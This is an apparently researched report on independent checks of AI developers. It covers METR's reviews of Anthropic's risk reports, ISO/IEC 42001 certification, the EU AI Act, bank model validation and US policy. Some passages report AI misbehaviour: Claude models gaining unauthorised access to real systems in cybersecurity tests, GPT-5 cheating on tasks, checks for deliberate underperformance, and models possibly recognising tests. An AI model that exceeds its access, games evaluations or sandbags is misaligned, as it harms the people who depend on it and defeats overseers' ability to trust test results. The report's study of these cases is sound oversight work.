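Steps 3 and 4 had problems that a better survey would not have solved. METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had stated this without arguing for it. Anthropic could have supported the claim by, for example, comparing AI systems with human experts in biology and cybersecurity. It also overlooked partial automation in step 4. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might speed up enormously even though the research was not fully automated.

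METR's ratings for the five claims it selected were:

| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
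| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic loses confidence that the model lacks this ability, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

These ratings come from an updated review, which METR wrote on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the miscount. METR recommends that readers use the original review, where it recorded the miscount as a significant issue with the adequacy of information. A reader who saw only the updated ratings might conclude that Anthropic had originally presented its evidence without serious error.

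METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered both versions on 27 April. Anthropic removed nothing. It did have the right to veto publication, and critics of METR's independence object to that term, among others.

### How a reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject its support

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't provide enough evidence to show this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

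Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Because the lowest answer box is so wide, staff might give a reassuring set of answers 95% of the time if the model is safe, and still 80% of the time if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after the survey is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

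The survey has barely changed the reviewer's estimate of the risk. Now suppose that a safe model would go through months of public use without incident 95% of the time, but a dangerous one only 5% of the time. With that evidence added, the chance of danger falls to about 0.5%. The reviewer now accepts that the risk is low, almost entirely because of evidence from outside the company's report.

The evidence that persuaded METR accumulated after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it could not have informed the decision to release it. A company that keeps a more capable model for internal use will have no record of public use, so if it repeats the same survey, it will have only the weak part of the case.

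### October and November 2026: two sections of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report again had separate sections on misalignment and on automated R&D. METR reviewed them under very different conditions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. In a heading of his newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed,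 which had been METR's main worry in March.

For the section on automated R&D, METR had much better access. Over 11 weeks from August to October, it interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not use the unreleased models itself.

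METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up research. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to trigger extra precautions before a catastrophe becomes likely.

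Anthropic had said publicly in August that it had not reached the threshold. According to an article carried by the investing platform Webull, it believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had saturated.

Its private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

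The public wording described the estimate accurately, since 1.97 is less than two, but the gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty about any such figure. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably picture 1.3 or 1.5, and would not know that the company thought it might already have passed 2. The public version should have included the central estimate and Anthropic's doubts about it, especially because a threshold depended on the answer.

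METR also made its own estimate, of a slightly different quantity. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa notes that neither 1.3 nor 3 times the earlier pace would have surprised them. In the main analysis, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica reports that different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the main figure to 1.4.

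In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

The assessment gives another reason for caution about staff surveys. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, their tasks are only part of building a model. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for a training run.

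On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the statement does not concede that the August report was wrong about the models of July. But about three months passed between the public "not yet" and "met", and during that time METR had seen a private text that put Anthropic much closer to the threshold.

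### Outside checks at other companies

METR has also worked with other companies, mostly in different ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk, from 16 February to 16 March, that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating without permission. METR wrote this assessment itself instead of reviewing one written by a company, which gave it more control over the questions. A reviewer of a company's report largely has to start with the risks the company chose to discuss.

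METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability, so METR used AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found this unlikely, though it detected many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist also increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. A later progress report (METR, 2026) describes METR's 2026 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release.

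Such evaluations can still depend heavily on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It could also query the model for ten working days, and it ran a few tests of its own.

METR could criticise the survey in such detail only because Anthropic had given it the questions and told it about the respondent who never directly answered. A company that published only its conclusion would have given METR far less to criticise, so the faults in Anthropic's reports do not show that other companies argue their cases better.

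### Five kinds of gap

The problems METR found, together with one that Anthropic found in its own work, fall into five kinds.

| Gap | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | The report treats a missing answer as a "no" | Compare totals with the individual records |
| Weak instrument | The lowest survey answer covers everything from 0% to just under 50% | Ask how likely the same result would be if the model were dangerous |
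| Missing argument | Anthropic gives no reason why AI research should be automated before other fields | Write the case out in steps and check the support for each one |
| Overstated certainty | The public reads "not yet by a factor of 2" about an estimate just below 2 | Compare the public wording with the internal estimate and its range |
| Stale evidence | The conclusion covers older models than those now in use | Compare the report's cut-off date with the newest model in use |

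A company's count of incidents can be wrong because it did not search all the relevant records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that the testers believed had no internet connection. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set that also involved internet access, which it noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident from the missed set. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

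Anthropic discovered the omission before METR had examined its records, because it had to collect them for someone else. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's remark in March that the public had used the model without major incidents. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, which is a reason not to assume that no incidents have occurred just because none are known.

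Leaving out a single word can overstate a result. The survey asked staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic omitted "modest" when it described the result, which made it sound as though staff had ruled out more than they had. METR graded the omission as minor and expected Anthropic to restore the word. Supplying a missing argument takes more work, and fixing a weak instrument may require a new study.

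Stale evidence is harder to avoid, because a careful review takes time. The May review's conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later and two months after its assessment of Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticized even the August report's original delay, writing that a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier now seemed like "quite a while".

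## What does an AI certificate prove?

Few buyers of AI will see a review as detailed as METR's. A supplier is more likely to show them a certificate, and its value depends on whether the certifier examined how a company runs its AI work, one of its products, or a person. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have separate rules for certifying each.

| Subject of the certificate | Rules for the certifier | What it supports | What it leaves open |
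|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The company has procedures for its AI work and follows them | How well any particular model performs |
| Product | ISO/IEC 17065 | The product met stated requirements when the certifier assessed it | Later versions, and anything the requirements omit |
| Person | ISO/IEC 17024, with a new edition in April 2026 | The person showed the required knowledge and skills | The quality of any particular piece of that person's work |

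### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The main AI certificate is for a management system, meaning the policies, duties and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work. The relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* as the first international standard of its kind for AI.

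To meet the standard, a company must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and decide how to deal with them. It must also monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. According to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, the standard's controls and guidance cover topics such as data quality and human oversight. Mohandas explains in a blog post on the annex that a company need not adopt all 38 controls, but must justify including or excluding each one in a document called the statement of applicability.

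The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how much a model's performance may differ between groups. The company decides both, as it does in the internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed.

### How a certification audit runs

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all kinds of management system, including those for quality and information security. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces most of both texts in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

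Suppose the company that makes the smile detector applies for a certificate. The certifier first asks whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the company properly without that material, the audit may not begin until they agree on access.

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the AI policy and the risk assessment, judge whether the company is ready, and write a report that they use to plan stage 2. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certifier, the visit usually takes two days.

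In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents prescribe. They interview people, watch them work and examine a sample of records. If the company's procedure requires an age test before every release, an auditor might pick several releases and ask for each test record. If a record were missing, the auditor would report a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditors must cite the requirement and the evidence, but they may not suggest a solution, because they might later have to judge their own advice.

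A company can get its certificate with minor nonconformities uncorrected, as long as the certifier accepts its plan to correct them. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify the correction, and must repeat stage 2 if it cannot do so within six months. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and reassesses the whole system in the third. A surveillance audit can be narrower than the original, but it must cover complaints, changes at the company and earlier nonconformities. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint.

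### What the certifier does with the company's own audits

Every surveillance audit must also cover the company's internal audits and its management review, in which senior managers go through the results. The certifier's reports must summarise the evidence about both.

A certifier mostly treats internal audit as one more procedure the company must have, whereas a financial auditor working under ISA 610 reperforms some of the internal auditors' work. For example, the certifier might confirm that internal auditors visited the smile-detector team in March, were independent of it, and checked that it repaired the two faults they found. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires interviews, observation and a review of records. It allows other methods but does not require anyone to rerun the age test. A certifier can therefore trace a claim back to the original record without finding out whether the recorded result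 was right.

The certifier may not do the company's internal audit, and ISO/IEC 42006 bars it from avoiding this rule by calling the audit an inspection or assessment. It also may not sell the company advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers were auditing AI management systems before there were specific rules for these audits. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the market was new and that people working in it needed their own competence criteria.

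An auditor now needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The auditor must also have 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's type of AI, such as computer vision, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed.

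An auditor with only one year of AI work could confirm that the company tested for bias, but might not notice that the test was badly designed. Until the end of 2027, team leaders may substitute information-security audits for the AI audits they would otherwise need.

The standard also sets how long an audit should take, based largely on how many people work on AI and what the company does with it. These are some of the figures, in auditor days, from Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by an audit firm:

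| People working on AI | AI producer | AI user | Company with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one day's work by one auditor, so two auditors could audit a producer with 30 AI staff in just over four days. Certifiers adjust the figures for complexity. Even so, this is enough time to learn whether a company follows its procedures, but far too little to test dozens of models.

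The audit report must give the criteria, the scope, the findings with their evidence, and any unresolved issues. It must also include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from samples. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to disclose any remote auditing. Surveillance reports must record how the company resolved earlier nonconformities and any significant changes since the last audit. This information would help a buyer, but the certifier gives the report to the company and must otherwise keep it confidential.

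### What a buyer can learn from the certificate

The scope statement lists the activities, products, services and sites that the certificate covers. A certificate for "development of image-recognition software, Leeds" does not cover a child-abuse screening tool that the same company builds in Dublin. To make it harder for a company to certify only its best-run department, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

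The certificate gives the version number of the statement of applicability, but not its contents. A buyer should ask the supplier for the full statement, because it shows which of the 38 controls the supplier left out and why. Without it, a supplier that excluded several controls looks the same as one that adopted them all.

Buyers can also ask the certifier to confirm the certificate's scope and current status, which it must normally do. This is worth doing because a certifier can suspend a certificate before its printed expiry date, for example if the company refuses a surveillance audit.

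The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The company may advertise that its management system is certified, but it breaks the rules if it puts the certification mark on a product, such as a photo booth.

### Who checks the certifier

A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier that issued it, so a national accreditation body assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. Accreditation bodies from other countries then assess that body against ISO/IEC 17011, in a process called peer evaluation. Regional groups organise these evaluations, and a global agreement connects the regions so that accreditation in one country is accepted in others.

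For example, BSI is a British certifier that also sells the British editions of the standards. In March 2026, it announced that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026). UKAS and the Dutch body, RvA, had already accredited it to do this.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) became the global organisation on 1 January 2026, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its sister organisation, ILAC. The IAF had overseen the agreement for certifiers, and ILAC the one for laboratories. Most of their members had transferred by mid-April, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Existing accredited certificates remain recognised, and Global ACI expects to accept the old marks until at least 1 January 2029. An IAF mark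 on a new certificate therefore gives a buyer no reason to think the certificate is out of date.

The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) is one of the regional groups. Under its procedures (APAC, 2026), evaluators from other accreditation bodies visit each member at least every four years and watch the member's staff assess certifiers. The evaluators donate their time, and the member pays their expenses. The evaluation report is normally confidential.

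Under these procedures, an accreditation body could be internationally recognised for AI almost four years before its peers fully examine how it handles AI. APAC (2025) lists AI management systems as a sub-scope, which is a specific subject within the broader field of management-system certification. A member already recognised in the broader field can add a sub-scope by declaring that it meets the requirements. APAC's management committee reviews the declaration, but evaluators do not fully examine the new work until their next visit.

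None of the organisations above the certifier has to examine an AI system. The accreditation body checks that the certifier audits properly, and other accreditation bodies check that it assesses certifiers properly. If the certifier is not required to rerun the age test, no organisation above it is required to either.

### How a certified company can sell a bad model

Suppose the company's procedure requires engineers to measure the smile detector's error rate for each age group, record the results and have a manager approve any difference. The detector fails for 3% of customers aged 45 or under and for 15% of older ones. The manager approves the difference, noting that most customers are young. The auditors find the test, the record and the signature, so the company keeps its certificate, although the photo booth still fails just as often for older customers.

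The result should be different if the company had set itself a limit of two percentage points. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the auditors to determine whether the company has met its own objectives, so they should report a 12-point difference as a failure. A company with a strict target can therefore get a nonconformity for a model that a company with no target could sell without getting one.

The auditors may also never look at the smile detector's records. If the company has 40 models and the auditors examine the files of five, chosen at random, they have a 12.5% chance of picking the detector. If they draw a new sample of five at the original audit and both surveillance audits, the chance that they pick it at least once is

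1 − (35/40)^3 ≈ 33%

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also includes a note that a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit.

But a product test has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the version tested. If the company updates the detector every month, it will release 36 versions during the three years of the certificate, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other 35. A procedure that requires engineers to test every version, and stops them from releasing any that fail, covers all 36, including those not yet designed. The procedure only helps if staff follow it between the auditors' visits and the company's limits are strict enough.

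A buyer therefore needs test results for the version on offer and some evidence about the process behind later updates. Product certifiers can combine the two. ISO allows them to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate within a product certification scheme to avoid repeating checks, but the product still needs its own assessment before it can carry a mark of conformity.

### Private schemes for AI systems

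Some private schemes certify particular AI systems. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures such agents. It combines a review of the certified company's safeguards with technical tests of the agent, which are repeated at least every three months. IEEE CertifAIEd, run by the engineers' association, assesses a system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For a company buying a customer-service agent, recent attack tests under AIUC-1 would be more direct evidence of security than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For a hiring tool, the CertifAIEd criteria on bias may be more relevant.

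Both organisations benefit when more companies want certificates. The start-up can sell them insurance, and IEEE sells training and credentials to the people who carry out its assessments. The insurer also has a financial reason to want demanding tests, because it has to pay when a certified agent causes a covered loss. But this incentive extends only to harms that lead to claims, which excludes cases such as a hiring agent unfairly rejecting an applicant who never finds out why.

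## When does the law require an outside check, and what does the regulator see?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, and Anthropic voluntarily let METR review its risk reports. Legislators can require outside checks, but most AI laws still let a company assess its own system first. The laws differ in who must check that assessment and how much of the evidence a regulator receives. A regulator that receives every report can compare companies and notice when a report is missing, while one that can only request documents needs a reason to ask for them.

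### Self-assessment, with documents on request

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts.

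Before a provider (usually the developer) sells a high-risk system, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers do this themselves for every use on the list except biometrics. The Act calls this internal control.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its staff check that the company's quality management system follows the Act's rules. They compare the technical documentation with the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirm that the company developed the software as the documents describe. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

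The company must keep the documentation for ten years and hand it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The authority can also demand the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Regulators don't see any test results unless they ask. The public can read a description of the system and the signed declaration in the database, but not the evidence behind them.

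The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. It can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does a narrow clerical task, as long as the provider documents its reasons and registers the system.

Self-assessment spares companies a wait for certifiers, who may be scarce. The Commission may later extend the notified-body route to other uses on the list, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Commission will find it hard to judge how well internal control prevents harm, because a self-assessed system with an undiscovered fault looks the same from outside as one with no fault.

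### When a notified body must take part

A notified body is a certifier that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. For biometric systems, which include remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, a provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Harmonised standards are European technical standards written to match the law, and common specifications are the Commission's substitute for them. Article 43 requires a notified body in four cases:

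- There is no harmonised standard, and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body is necessary only for the restricted part.

None of this would apply to the photo booth's smile detector, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only detects a smile. If the company sold the same detector to shops to infer whether customers were happy, the detector would become an emotion recognition system. The company would then need a notified body unless a suitable standard was available and the company had followed all of it.

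Providers can normally pick any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The regulator then sees the evidence before the system goes into use.

For AI in regulated products, the product's own law determines how the AI is assessed. Such AI counts as high-risk only where that law requires a third-party assessment, so a notified body usually checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this option for products containing AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's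 requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment also removed machinery from this group of products, so an AI safety component in a factory machine is no longer assessed under Article 43.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the particular AI system. It can inspect the training and test data and ask for more evidence. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has no comparable duty to test. The notified body must tell the national authority that supervises it which certificates it has issued, refused or withdrawn, but it does not routinely send the authority its whole file.

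For AI in products, the original Act applied only the parts of this procedure on technical documentation. The amended version adds an assessment of the quality management system and continuing surveillance of it, so the notified body will also look at how the manufacturer handles later changes. A substantial modification to any high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning after release does not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

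None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The requirements for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment. Certifiers (notified bodies) that already assess products under the older laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

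Systems already on the market benefit most from the delay. If a company starts selling its hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules will not apply to that software. A competitor that launches identical software in January 2028 will have to complete the assessment. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

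### Reports that go to the EU AI Office

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making weapons or loss of control over the model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that providers may show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but the Act still applies to its models.

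A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks, then a Model Report for each model. In the report, the company describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is therefore an internal audit report, much like the Anthropic risk reports that METR reviewed. Unlike under internal control, the company sends its report to the AI Office around the time of release, without waiting for a request. It publishes at most a summary, and only if doing so would help people assess or reduce the risks.

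The Code also expects an outside check. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, qualified independent evaluators must assess the model for systemic risk unless the model is already proven comparably safe to another model, or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

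Both exceptions leave room for argument. The company itself first judges whether its new model is as safe as the last one. A company that offers evaluators little time or burdensome contracts may truthfully report that it found none. Charnock and colleagues also note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The AI Office can question these judgments because it has the report and can demand more evidence.

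Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists its powers. It may:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model
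- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the EU AI Office's first tool, with its formal powers held in reserve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the demand for documents as the foundation of the system, since the Office cannot judge a model it knows nothing about. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Office can fine a company just for refusing such a request. The Office also has sources of information that companies do not control. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, employees can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can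 complain about its provider.

With some exceptions, the 2026 amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of finished AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and the Office can appoint independent auditors to help. If a company refuses an inspection, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. If such a system needs a third-party conformity assessment, the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays it.

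### Bank examiners and internal validators

American bank supervision is older than any AI law and works differently. Banks employ people to test the models their colleagues build, and government examiners can then assess how well those people do their job.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically analyse a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed.

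Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, and a year later 7% have defaulted. A validator might compare the two figures, a check the agencies call outcomes analysis, and find that the developers trained the model on loans from an unusually good year. If the validator is an expert but reports to the manager whose bonus depends on new loans, the finding may never leave the department. The lending team may also ignore the finding if the validator is independent but junior.

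Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. Internal audit then evaluates whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, generally without repeating the validators' work. The agencies also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code or data.

The 2026 guidance also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This gives banks more freedom than the IIA's three lines model would. The agencies still ask that reviewers be independent enough to stay objective, but an examiner will find that harder to verify than a reporting line.

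An examiner can ask for the validators' files and see what they challenged and what changed as a result. The public normally sees none of this, because examination findings are confidential.

The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents that the guidance rescinds, including an examiners' booklet on model risk and 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

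It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that talks to the same customers about their loans. The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools, and KPMG (2026) reports that they plan to request information about how banks use AI models, including these. They have not yet settled what effective challenge would mean for a system that produces text instead of estimates that a validator can compare with later defaults.

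### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators must disclose that, but SB 53 does not require it to hire any.

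The state also receives information that the public does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

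Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, relying on disclosure about third-party assessment instead of requiring an audit. It sets a shorter deadline than California's law for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

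California has considered stronger outside checks. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection against lawsuits. It did not pass that year. Licensed certifiers would let a state supervise many developers with few staff of its own. But developers could choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would still have to check the certifiers' work.

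Elsewhere, New York City's bias-audit law requires outside audits of hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for the largest online platforms.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen promises over legislation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

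1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The second and fourth layers resemble an internal audit function, which Stelling and colleagues had found missing from the published frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia.

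The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies (SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns) and announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

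| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its own deadline and still have no audit conclusion a year later. The commitment to hold the board meeting is even weaker, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold it.

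Another problem is that each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Until those standards are in place, the auditor may have few agreed criteria and may be able to offer only advice, not assurance. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will also write much of what their auditors test them against.

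The auditors' findings go to the board. The published terms do not require a company to send them to the government or the public. Outsiders may be able to confirm that an auditor exists without learning what the auditor found.

### Amodei's proposal and the "regulatory capture" objection

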